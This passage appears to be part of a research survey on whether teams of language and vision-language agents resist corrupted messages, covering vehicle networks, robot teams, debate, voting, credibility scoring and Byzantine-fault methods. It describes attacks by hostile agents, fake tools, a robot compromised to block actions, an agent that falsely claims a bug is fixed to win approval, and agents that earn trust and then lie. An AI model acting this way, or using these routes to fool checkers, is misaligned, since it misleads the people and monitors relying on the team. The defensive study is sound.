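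The defence was also not tested on honest traffic. With an F1 of 67%, it could raise many false alarms, and discarding an honest warning could cause the crash that the warning was meant to prevent. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* notes that security researchers have barely studied this trade-off between blocking false messages and losing honest ones in vehicle networks.

The simulator also paused until every model had answered, so slow checks carried no penalty. GPT-4.1's checks took 0.98 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel nearly 14 metres, and Claude Sonnet 4's took 3.1 seconds, or 43 metres. Gao and colleagues put the limit for real-time use at 20 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the task. *CADET* (2026) found that even smaller VLMs took more than 200 milliseconds, which is far too slow for safety-critical coordination.

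Smaller specialised models may speed up decisions. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a compact model to imitate larger ones and cut decision time from 10 seconds to under half a second. However, a program gave the simulated cars written descriptions of the traffic, so the model did not have to process images.

### Choosing messages by confidence

*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which every sender is honest but some have a poor view. Each car first broadcasts only its position and heading. A car that needs help then contacts those within 50 metres that are moving towards its goal. They reply with the objects they have detected and a confidence value for each. UNCAP calibrates these values on images with known answers, so that they reflect how often detections are correct.

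When two cars detect the same object, the recipient uses the higher confidence. The value of the message is

I = log(max(pᵢ, pⱼ) / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the recipient's confidence and pⱼ the sender's. If the recipient is 30% confident and the sender 70%, the message is worth log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. GPT-4o then uses the combined information to decide, for instance, whether to merge onto a motorway.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this in four CARLA scenarios. Cars that broadcast everything without combining it by confidence scored 52.4. Adding the confidence rule raised the score to 78.8. Contacting only selected cars raised it slightly further, to 80.3, and cut the data sent from 89 to 33 kilobytes.

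The benefit over driving without messages is less clear, because one of the figures for cars without communication is probably wrong. Bhatt and colleagues report that these cars scored 48.9, completed 39.7% of their routes and had a penalty factor of 0.62. In the other four conditions, the score is close to route completion multiplied by the penalty factor, but for cars without communication that product is only about 25.

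UNCAP was not tested with false messages, and its confidence rule would probably handle them badly. The larger of the two confidences is never below the recipient's own, so *I* is never negative and the formula cannot mark a message as misleading. A dishonest sender claiming 99% confidence would get a value of 1.19 and outrank the honest sender at 0.85.

A second rule compares the probability the VLM assigns to its plan with and without a message, and excludes the message if it does not raise that probability. Taken literally, the rule could exclude a warning the car needs. For example, if a car plans to merge and another car reports fast traffic in the lane, the report should make merging less probable.

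UNCAP handles missing messages more cautiously, at least when merging. The instructions tell the model not to merge if it has no descriptions of other cars. A message that describes one distant car and leaves out a closer one would not trigger this rule.

### Warnings that a car cannot check

A car that acts on a warning before it can see the hazard has to trust the sender. In *LANTERN*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such warnings help by running the same CARLA hazards with and without them. In one kind of scenario, a large parked vehicle hides a pedestrian who is about to step into the road. The warnings were true because the simulator wrote them from its own record of events. They raised a VLM driving model's score for safety, progress, early reaction and recovery from 34.6 to 75.5 out of 100.

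This large benefit suggests that a false warning might also change the car's behaviour a lot. The benchmark pairs each hazard route with a matching route that has no hazard and no warning, to catch models that brake even when there is no hazard. Sending the warning on the hazard-free route would directly measure how much a false alarm worsens the car's driving.

### Robot teams, and tests on real machines

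Cooperating robots can also fail without any false messages if one of them doesn't share a fact the others need. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave three simulated robots different views and facts, then asked them to decide together whether an action was safe. In one case, one robot knew that fruit with black dots was spoiled, while another could see the tomato for a sandwich. The first robot never mentioned the rule, and the team decided to serve the sandwich.

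In the kitchen tasks, robots failed to share necessary information in 62% of the runs that ended in a wrong decision. HUDDLE, a procedure that makes robots share facts and observations before they vote, reduced this to 5%. It raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points across the tests. In a difficult hospital task, it raised the accuracy of even GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, by 8 and 17 points respectively. But it cannot correct a robot that misreads what it sees, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues assumed every robot was honest.

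Under an optional rule in HUDDLE, the team holds back if a minority votes to hold back and confirms its vote. A single compromised robot could therefore block any action, much as false hazards kept the SafeCoop cars from finishing their routes. It could not use this rule to force a dangerous action, but it could still mislead the other robots with false evidence.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot teams run by language models and traced 61.5% of 832 unsafe events to forwarded messages (*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*).

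Tests on physical machines are rare and have addressed other questions. *CoPlanVLM* (2026) ran on two TurtleBot 4 robots, which are small and wheeled, with three instructions. One VLM planned both robots' paths, so the test does not show how one model responds to another's false message. *Multi-Agent Robotic Control with Onboard Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran its models on a real onboard computer, but the robot and the warehouse were simulated. Liu and colleagues list V2X-VLM, a 2024 system that plans from real-world driving data, but its evaluation is "open loop": the model's decisions do not change what happens next. Such a test can show that a false message changes the planned path, but not whether the car would detect the error and recover as it got closer.

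## Can agents detect and discount a corrupted message?

Agents can often discount a corrupted message if they can check it against an uncorrupted source, such as the image, a vision tool, another agent's work or the sender's record. Two methods for vision-language teams, EAGLE and DART, improved accuracy by about one to three points over ordinary debate, but the tests covered only the models' own mistakes. The tests with deliberately faulty agents used text-only teams. In one of these, two simple checks recovered 96% of the score lost to a faulty agent. Methods that rely on a sender's stated confidence can fail badly when a single agent reports a false confidence level.

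### Checking a message against the image

The most direct way to check a claim about a photo is to look at the photo. SafeCoop's perception check did this with a car's front camera, and ViF draws the next agent's attention to the relevant part of the image. EAGLE, the method that *Seeing Before Agreeing* proposes, makes each agent reveal which regions it relied on. Three different VLMs work through up to five steps:

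1. A small language model reads the question, without the image, and decides what kind of evidence it needs: a single object, several related objects, the whole scene, or exact details such as text or a count.
2. Each agent answers alone. It also draws boxes around the regions that support its answer and states in one sentence what they show.
3. A program compares the answers and the evidence. If all three answers agree and the evidence matches, the team stops.
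4. Otherwise, each agent looks at the image again, this time with its own earlier output, the other agents' outputs and the result of the comparison.
5. If the team still has no agreed and supported answer, the program goes through the answers in order of votes. It accepts the first that has at least two supporters with matching evidence. If there is none, the answer with the most votes wins.

Two boxes match if their overlap is more than 0.4 of the total area they cover. For example, two squares 100 pixels wide match if one is 40 pixels to the right of the other (60/140, or 0.43), but not if it is 50 pixels to the right (50/150, or 0.33). Every box that one agent draws must match one of the other agent's boxes, and vice versa. The small language model also checks that the agents' one-sentence claims are compatible, since two agents can look at the same object and report different colours.

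In one example, three agents were asked the colour of a person's backpack. Two drew boxes around the backpack and answered grey. The third mistook a nearby white chair for the backpack and answered white. After seeing the other agents' boxes, it looked again and changed its answer to grey.

EAGLE averaged 72.7% on six sets of questions about images, compared with 69.6% for debate followed by a vote and 66.4% for the best single-model method. On four of these sets, EAGLE averaged 80.7%. Removing the boxes, so that agents described their evidence only in words, lowered this average by 3.3 points. Removing the first step, which tells agents what kind of evidence to box, lowered it by 3.2 points. Revising more than once gave no further benefit.

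The evidence affects the final decision less than the design suggests. In a team of three, only one answer can have two or more supporters. That answer wins whether or not their evidence matches, because without a match the answer with the most votes is chosen. The fifth step can therefore differ from a majority vote only when all three agents disagree. Yet replacing the step with a vote lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions on which three agents should nearly always produce a majority. The published rule does not explain that drop, which may be due to chance.

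EAGLE was not tested with corrupted messages. Its agents first answer independently, so a false message cannot influence anyone until the fourth step, when agents can check it against the image. But if the message persuades one of the two honest agents, the false answer wins by two votes to one, regardless of what the boxes show. An attacker could also keep a correct box and change only the claim about what it contains. The method does not help an agent that lacks the image, such as the text-only reasoner in *Be My Eyes*.

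### Checking against a vision tool

Agents that misread an image may keep misreading it no matter how long they debate. *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore brings in outside evidence when agents disagree. Three VLMs first answer alone and give their reasons. A language model then looks for points of disagreement and chooses tools that could settle them. If one agent says that some aeroplanes are green and the others say they are blue, the language model calls a tool that reports the attributes of objects. Other tools locate objects, read text or judge spatial relations.

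Another step scores how well each agent's answer fits the tools' findings. If *m* tools report, agent *i* receives

Sᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent agrees with tool *j* and 0 if it does not. An agent that agrees with two tools out of three scores 0.67. The agents read the findings, the scores and one another's answers, then answer again. Finally, a separate VLM picks the best answer.

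DART scored 68.9% on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that combine images with general knowledge, compared with 65.5% for debate with a judge. It led by 2.4 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and by 1.2 points on NaturalBench, which targets visual mistakes that people rarely make. The table shows how changes to the method affected its A-OKVQA score.

| Version of DART | Score |
|---|---|
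| Full method | 68.9% |
| No agreement scores | 67.8% |
| No tool for locating objects | 66.5% |
| One general VLM in place of all the tools | 66.0% |
| No tool findings | 65.7% |
| Three copies of one model as agents | 65.3% |
| No discussion after the tools report | 62.5% |

The tools' findings contributed more than the agreement scores, which are also a poor guide to whether an agent is right. The scores differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the agents' own stated confidence.

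The benefit may shrink as agents get better at interpreting images. Sivakumaran and colleagues used agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When *Seeing Before Agreeing* tested DART on its own set of mostly larger models, DART's average score was only half a point higher than that of debate with a vote.

DART's tests also covered only ordinary disagreements. Its design should work against a single altered message, because one agent's false answer conflicts with the others and prompts a tool call. It offers much less protection against a bad photo that misleads every agent in the same way, because the agents may not disagree.

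### Checking against other agents

Huang and colleagues tested two defences against deliberate faults in the text-only teams they used to compare chains, flat teams and hierarchies. The "Challenger" adds a passage to each agent's role description allowing the agent to dispute other agents' messages. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects the errors it finds.

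The table shows the programming scores of the Self-collaboration chain without faults, with faulty instructions for its coder (AutoTransform), and with altered messages from the coder (AutoInject).

| Defence | No faults | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

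The paper's abstract states that the defences recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. The figure is actually a share of the lost score:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

The team solved 54 fewer of the 164 problems with the faulty coder, and the two defences together raised the number solved by 52. When messages were altered, the defences recovered 93% of the loss.

This result is impressive, but it is the best case from two teams doing one task. Programming also suits such checks, because an agent can compare code with a precise specification. The same combination, C+I, lost far more accuracy to garbled messages in the *MA-Mesh* experiments.

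Agents that check one another can also trust a reassuring statement too readily. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent spotted a bug in another agent's code. The second agent returned the same faulty line with a comment saying the bug had been corrected, and the first agent approved it. They report that such comments could mislead all six systems they studied.

### Checking against the sender's record

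A team that works together for some time can learn which members to trust. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with a credibility of, for example, 0.5. After each question, a judge model rates the team's answer and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The agent's credibility then changes from c to

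c(1 + ηkr)

where r is the rating, from −1 to 1, k is the agent's contribution, and η controls how quickly credibility changes. Agents that contribute to bad answers lose influence over later ones.

A weighted vote shows the effect, although the actual system usually gives the scores to a coordinator model that writes the final answer. Suppose η is 0.6, two honest agents read a speed limit as 30, three hostile agents say 80, and the same split occurs with each new sign. When 80 wins, the judge gives a rating of −1 and assigns a third of the responsibility to each hostile agent. This multiplies each hostile agent's credibility by 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8.

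| Sign | Weight behind 30 | Weight behind 80 | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 | 3 × 0.50 = 1.50 | 80 |
| Second | 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 | 3 × 0.40 = 1.20 | 80 |
| Third | 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 | 3 × 0.32 = 0.96 | 30 |

The honest minority wins after two mistakes. But if the judge had wrongly approved the first answer, each hostile agent's weight would have risen to 0.60, giving the false answer a total weight of 1.80 on the second sign.

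Ebrahimi and colleagues tested text-only teams of two honest and three hostile agents, built on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A coordinator that used credibility scores was usually more accurate than the same coordinator without them. With Qwen2.5-7B agents on GSM8K, for example, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. But a simple majority vote was even more accurate on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were hostile. Some hostile agents had switched to the correct answer during the discussion, so they were less persistent than a real attacker would be.

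The method depends heavily on how capable the judge is. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if a team needs a highly capable judge, it may be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

An agent's good record is also weak evidence that its message arrived unaltered. If an attacker changes a trusted agent's answer from 30 to 80, the false answer gets that agent's full credibility. An agent could also behave well until its credibility is high and then lie when it matters. Credibility scores are best suited to agents that are persistently unreliable. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test the scores on tasks with images.

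### The classical limit on faulty members

Computer scientists studied systems with unreliable members long before language models existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a city who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors and may tell different generals different things. Members that can behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages, are therefore called "Byzantine".

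Suppose a commander sends an order to two other generals, B and C. B is told to attack, but C says the commander told him to retreat. Either C is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and B cannot tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. Three generals therefore cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor, but a fourth general can supply a report that breaks the tie.

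In general, if messages are unsigned and *f* members are faulty, agreement is guaranteed only if the number of members *n* satisfies

n > 3f

A group of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members, but not three. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because C can no longer invent an order from the commander.

A procedure that meets the limit ensures that the loyal agents settle on the same plan, and that they follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal. It does not ensure that what they agree on is true. If every loyal agent misreads a blurred sign as 80, they can still meet the requirement by agreeing on 80.

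### How six faulty agents out of seven can give good results

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy from text-only teams in which six of the seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. That share is far above the classical limit, which applies to a different and harder problem than the one their method, CP-WBFT, solves.

The "Byzantine" agents in Zheng and colleagues' experiment are weaker models that follow the rules and answer as well as they can. In one version, the honest agent is GPT-4o mini and the other six are GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers chose ten questions per dataset to favour the stronger model. Each agent states its confidence and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group of agents then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters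 matters only in a tie.

One agent can therefore outvote six. If the strong agent answers 43 with a confidence of 0.9, and the six others answer 49 with an average confidence of 0.6, the team answers 43. This works when confident agents tend to be right, but this can't be assumed in the classical problem because a traitor can claim any confidence.

The supposedly faulty agents were often right. On GSM8K, 70% of first answers in the fully connected team were correct, so even if the one honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time. On XSTest, which tests whether models respond appropriately to questions that may sound dangerous, the weaker agents did much worse, and the fully connected team got only 30% of its decisions right.

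A second version replaces stated confidence with an estimate from a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity as input. Teams using this version made every decision correctly on both datasets, although all six weaker agents appear to have started with wrong answers. However, the classifier was trained on examples labelled as correct or incorrect, and it needs access to every agent's internal activity. An attacker who controlled an agent could falsify that agent's estimate.

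### When a sender lies about its confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT using stated confidence against agents that gave wrong answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores the sender's confidence. In SAC, each recipient scores its own answer and every message it receives. It discards up to a set number of the messages that score lower than its own answer, then revises its answer using the rest.

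The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents in fully connected teams of seven, before and after six rounds of text-only discussion. The first three tests had one hostile agent and two weak honest ones, and the last had three hostile agents.

| Test | Strong agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o mini | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| Commonsense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
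| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

A more capable model did not protect the team from a bad rule. The GPT-5.6-Sol agents solved every problem alone, but under CP-WBFT they gave up nine in ten of their correct answers. SAC prevented most of this loss, but the agents still did worse than they would have without communicating. Because these strong agents were four of the seven, a simple majority vote on all seven agents' first answers would have been right every time.

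SAC depends on how well recipients judge the messages they receive. Lee and colleagues prove that, if agents have enough links and few enough hostile neighbours, the messages that survive the filter score at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable message. This doesn't guarantee that the surviving messages are correct, because a persuasive false answer may score highly. They also tested only one kind of hostile behaviour, and an attacker that tailors its arguments to the recipient could do more damage.

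### What checking costs

Extra model calls are the easiest cost to measure. EAGLE averaged 4.1 VLM calls per question, slightly fewer than ordinary debate at 4.3, because it often stops after the first round. That count leaves out the small language model that compares answers and evidence. DART took 33 seconds per question, compared with 22 to 28 for debate and less than half a second for each agent's model alone. SAC needs

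n(1 + 2T)

calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds, which is 91 for seven agents and six rounds. Credibility scoring adds two calls to the judge in each round. A one-sentence warning in the agents' instructions, which the MINT study tested, needs no extra calls.

Checks can also suppress a correct minority. In SAC, an overconfident but wrong agent may give its correct neighbours low scores and discard their messages. In DART, an agent that sees something the tools missed receives a low agreement score. Under credibility scoring, the only correct agent loses influence relative to the others whenever the judge approves their wrong answer. An evaluation that reports only how many false messages a check catches would not show when correct agents are discounted.

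A corrupted checker could do more damage than an ordinary faulty agent because other agents defer to it. DART instructs its agents to treat the tools' findings as factual unless they notice something clearly wrong. Its guidance for choosing tools describes the spatial tool as having "perfect understanding", although that tool is also a VLM. An attacker who controlled a tool could therefore influence all three agents. Fake tools were among the strongest attacks in the HAM³ experiments, and an Inspector that intercepts every message would be a similarly attractive target. None of the tests of EAGLE, DART or the Inspector included a corrupted checker.

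### Errors that no vote reveals

Comparing agents with one another cannot expose a mistake that they all make. Before EAGLE was built, three different VLMs answered 300 questions about fine visual details. When the agents agreed and had boxed the same regions, they were right 86% of the time (92 of 107 questions). When they agreed but had boxed different regions, they were right 78% of the time (66 of 85). The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. In the other 15 of the 107 cases, all three agents boxed the same regions and gave the same wrong answer, which EAGLE's rule would normally accept at once.

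Using different models exposes some hidden errors. DART found an average of 1.32 disagreements per question among three different models, but only 0.49 among three copies of the same model. Different models can still make the same mistake, especially if the image itself is unclear.

*DREAM* (2026) describes a debate that went wrong in this way. The agents had to say whether a photo showed the Ringkirche, a church. At the standard resolution, they based their debate on a detailed description of pink flowers and a bumblebee that were not in the photo, and they never answered the question. The paper's method first tries the image at several resolutions and uses the one at which the model is least uncertain. At double the resolution, the uncertainty score fell from 0.258 to 0.106, and the agents recognised the church. This is a single, selected example. The check does not depend on agents disagreeing,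 but it could still fail if a model is confidently wrong at every resolution.

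## Is a team more robust than a single model, and what is a fair comparison?

A team often copes better with one corrupted agent than a single model does with the same share of corrupted inputs. This is mainly because the clean agents outvote the corrupted one, and discussion adds less. The best-controlled experiment used text-only agents. When one agent in three had read false information, debate did no better than a vote among agents that never communicated, though it often did better when most agents had read it. Voting protects much less against a bad input that misleads every agent in the same way. A large comparison of debate and voting on image questions did not disturb the inputs, so it measured accuracy rather than robustness.

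### One vote, several baselines

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is wrong 20% of the time. By the earlier formula for independent errors, their majority vote fails 10.4% of the time. Now suppose an attacker makes one agent wrong every time. The majority is then right only if both other agents are right, which happens 64% of the time, so the vote fails 36% of the time.

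Whether 36% is a good result depends on the comparison. One clean agent fails 20% of the time, so the team looks fragile beside it. A single agent that the attacker always corrupts fails every time, which makes the team look excellent. Neither comparison is fair, because a third of the team's agents are corrupted. A single agent corrupted on a third of the questions fails with probability

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.467

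The team beats this 46.7% by about 11 points. *MA-Mesh* compared its teams with a single model that faced a fault in every run.

These three voters never exchanged a message, so the 11 points come from voting alone. A team that communicates must do better than 36% to show that communication helps. An *exposure-matched baseline* allows this comparison by giving agents that do not communicate the same share of corrupted inputs as the team.

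The pattern of corruption matters as well as the share of inputs corrupted. In each row of the table, that share is a third, and a corrupted agent always gives the wrong answer.

| Where the corruption falls | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Vote of three, same agent corrupted on every question | 36.0% |
| Vote of three, all agents corrupted on the same third of questions | 40.3% |
| Vote of three, each agent corrupted on its own random third | 45.0% |
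| Single agent, corrupted on a third of questions | 46.7% |

In the third row, at least two agents are corrupted on 26% of the questions, so the clean agents often lose their majority.

Adding voters reduces failures in the first row but barely does so in the second. With four clean agents and one corrupted agent, the vote fails 18% of the time, less often than a single clean agent. But if the same bad input reaches every agent on a third of the questions, even a thousand agents will fail on that third.

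### Misspelt questions that every agent reads

*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on this kind of shared bad input. Groups of 1 to 25 text-only agents answered noisy mathematics questions, and the most common answer won. The agents in each group were separate samples from one model. The tests covered six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and four question sets, from school arithmetic to competition problems.

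There were three kinds of noise:

- Random punctuation marks, at three intensities.
- Typing errors that an attack program aims at important words (R²ATA).
- Real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history (WikiTypo).

Averaged over models and question sets, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one agent to 77.4% with 25, and the largest gain came with the first five. Larger groups solved more noisy questions, but they still lost a similar share of the questions they could solve without noise, so the attack success rate stayed almost the same. WikiTypo did the most damage, lowering accuracy by about 8% at every group size, and its attack success rate usually stayed above 10% even with 25 agents.

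Some misspellings removed information that the agents needed. In a question about selling eggs, "with four" became "Width four", and a model did not subtract the four eggs used for baking, so it answered 26 dollars instead of 18. If most samples misread the question in this way, the vote will also be wrong.

Voting can even increase the damage from noise. Suppose noise lowers a model's chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly from 60% to 40%. A single agent loses 20 points, but a majority vote of 25 agents falls from 84.6% to 15.4%, a loss of 69 points, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely. If the noise lowers the chance from 90% to 70% instead, the single agent again loses 20 points, but the vote loses less than two. The overall effect depends on how many questions the noise pushes from above 50% to below it. This may be why Alavi and colleagues found that larger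 groups reduced the attack success rate on the two easier sets, GSM8K and MultiArith, but hardly at all on the harder ones.

The attack success rate also needs its own baseline, because some answers change by chance. An agent that is right 60% of the time will fail 40% of its second attempts at a clean question, even if it got the first one right. A vote among 25 such agents will fail only 15% of the time. Chance failures should therefore become rarer as a group grows, so a constant attack success rate could hide a growing effect of the noise. Comparing two clean runs at each group size would show whether it does.

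### A medical team with better tools

Pan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *EH-Benchmark*, report much greater stability from a team that answers questions about eye images. One agent retrieves information from ophthalmology websites. A second chooses among specialised programs that find lesions, outline parts of the eye or grade diabetic eye disease. A third checks the results and can order another attempt. The researchers shuffled the options in 1,250 multiple-choice questions and replaced words in the wrong options with synonyms. They report that the team's consistency fell by 0.54%, less than that of either single model.

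It isn't clear what the 0.54% figure measures. Pan and colleagues define consistency as the share of questions answered correctly both before and after the change. Calculating it requires both runs, so consistency has no earlier value to fall from. The 0.54% may be the change in accuracy.

The images also stayed the same. The specialised programs analyse the image, so shuffling the answer options does not affect their findings. The result shows that the team tolerates reworded options, but does not show how it handles a blurred or altered scan.

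The comparison included only two single models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and neither had the team's retrieval system or specialised programs. The team scored 4,154 of a possible 5,000 points and Qwen2.5-32B scored 2,465, with four points given for a correct answer and fewer for a near miss. A fair test would give the single model the same web pages and program outputs.

Pan and colleagues' main results, on undisturbed questions, show how much the baseline matters. Their main team ran on GPT-4.1. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

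| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify lesions or structures in an image | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.787 |
| Diagnose a disease from an image | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.662 |
| Case reports: specific features | 0.574 | 0.651 | 0.700 |
| Case reports: disease | 0.798 | 0.896 | 0.885 |
| Case reports: clinical decisions | 0.758 | 0.921 | 0.919 |

The team led by far on tasks its specialised programs were trained to do. On two of the three kinds of case-report question, it did no better than GPT-4.1 alone. Pan and colleagues report that the full system improved clinical decisions by 21% over GPT-4o, but most or all of that improvement probably comes from the newer model, GPT-4.1. They also note that the retrieval agent sometimes found the correct answer directly on a web page, which is useful in a clinic but is little evidence of the value of teamwork.

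### Three agents, some of them misinformed

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the clearest test of whether communication itself makes a team more robust. The study is called MINT, after its collection of 10,278 passages that language models wrote to mislead. Three text-only agents debated a question after none, one, two or all three of them had read a false passage about it. The agents received the passage as extra information, with no hint that it might be false, and none was told to deceive the others.

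The questions came from three datasets. The agents had to choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence (WinoGrande), judge whether an action is wrong (ETHICS), or find facts that take several steps to find (Complex Web Questions, or CWQ). They ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

An agent working alone lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy after reading a false passage about the question. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler of similar length changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. The loss in these text-only agents therefore came from the false content, not the extra length.

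For the exposure-matched baseline, Becker and colleagues sampled three independent answers from the same model and took a majority vote. They gave the false passage to as many samples as there were agents who read it in the debate, and used the same random draw to choose which agents or samples read it.

With no misinformed agents, the debate and the vote did not differ significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons. With one misinformed agent, the debate was never significantly better. When the debate also ended in a vote, it was 7 to 12 points worse than the vote alone on ETHICS for all three models. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others before the vote, whereas independent samples outvoted it.

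When two or three agents were misinformed, debate with GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS was up to 24 points more accurate than a vote among equally exposed agents. With Llama-3.3, debate helped on ETHICS, and on CWQ when all three agents were misinformed, but it was 7 points worse than the vote on WinoGrande. A debate among three misinformed agents was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read the passage.

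Some of the 24 points may come from the debaters reconsidering over several turns, rather than from agents talking one another out of the false claim. Hao and colleagues' text-only agents improved considerably when they reconsidered alone. The baseline matches the debate's exposure but not its number of turns or token use. Each independent sample answered once, and the vote used 900 to 4,800 tokens per question, against 10,000 to 50,000 for a debate. A third group of agents, each reconsidering alone for as many turns as the debate lasted, would separate the two explanations.

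The single agent and the debate also used different system prompts. For Llama-3.3 on CWQ, the debate prompt alone lowered a single agent's accuracy from 64% to 53%, so the comparison on that dataset is somewhat unfair to debate.

Becker and colleagues also based these results only on passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading, which left 98 questions from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. On ETHICS and WinoGrande, confirmed passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as unconfirmed ones. With so few questions, a small advantage for debate could have gone unnoticed.

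### How the false answer spread

Over a whole debate, the misinformed agent persuaded more peers than an uninformed agent did because it disagreed with them more often. In debates with one misinformed agent, it disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, while two agents that had not read the passage disagreed with each other in 7% to 39%. When agents disagreed, an uninformed agent adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than it adopted another uninformed peer's.

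Comparing the adoption rates needs some care because the two groups were arguing for answers of different quality. An uninformed agent that disagrees with its peers usually has the correct answer, and correct answers may be easier to defend.

The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Its position was assigned at random, and the speaking order stayed the same in every turn.

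Speaking order mattered even more under the "consensus" rule, which makes the last speaker's answer the team's decision. With one misinformed agent, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on ETHICS for every model, and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS. Most of that gap came from debates where the misinformed agent spoke last. With three misinformed agents, consensus did about as well as voting, or better. A team that expects a small minority of bad inputs should therefore vote, or at least vary who speaks last.

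True information spread between agents better than false information. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a correct passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced 25% to 28% of the damage of giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on CWQ, where GLM-4.7 showed none.

Becker and colleagues then added a sentence to the agents' instructions warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 points under voting. When only one agent had read it, the gains were smaller, at 6 to 10 points, and did not appear in every case. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and no change was statistically significant.

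The warning adds little overhead and seems worth using, although these samples are too small to rule out modest harm when the information is true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote worked less well. It changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 7 or 8 points for two models.

### What a 17-fold error amplification can mean

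Two figures from Google seem to show much larger differences between teams and single models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, on tasks that included web research, financial analysis, planning in a game and software repair. It reports that "independent" teams, whose agents never communicate, amplify errors 17.2-fold, while "centralized" teams, in which an orchestrator delegates and checks work, amplify them 4.4-fold.

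On Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. The figures cannot be rates in that sense, because a mistake cannot reach the final result more than 100% of the time. The paper defines amplification as a ratio:

A = E_team / E_single

where E is the probability of failure. Applied to whole tasks, this definition cannot produce 17.2 either. The single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. The table compares the ratios implied by the average success rates with the reported amplification.

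| Arrangement | Success rate | Implied failure ratio | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized (agents debate) | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid (orchestrator and peer messages) | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The latest version of the paper labels the large figures "trace-level". They come from an analysis of the tokens that agents produced while working. Whole-task failure is a separate measure in the paper, so an amplification of 17.2 does not mean that a team gives 17 times as many wrong answers.

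It cannot mean that errors spread from agent to agent either, because independent agents exchange no messages. Their errors can only accumulate, as each agent makes its own mistakes and the final step combines their work without checking it.

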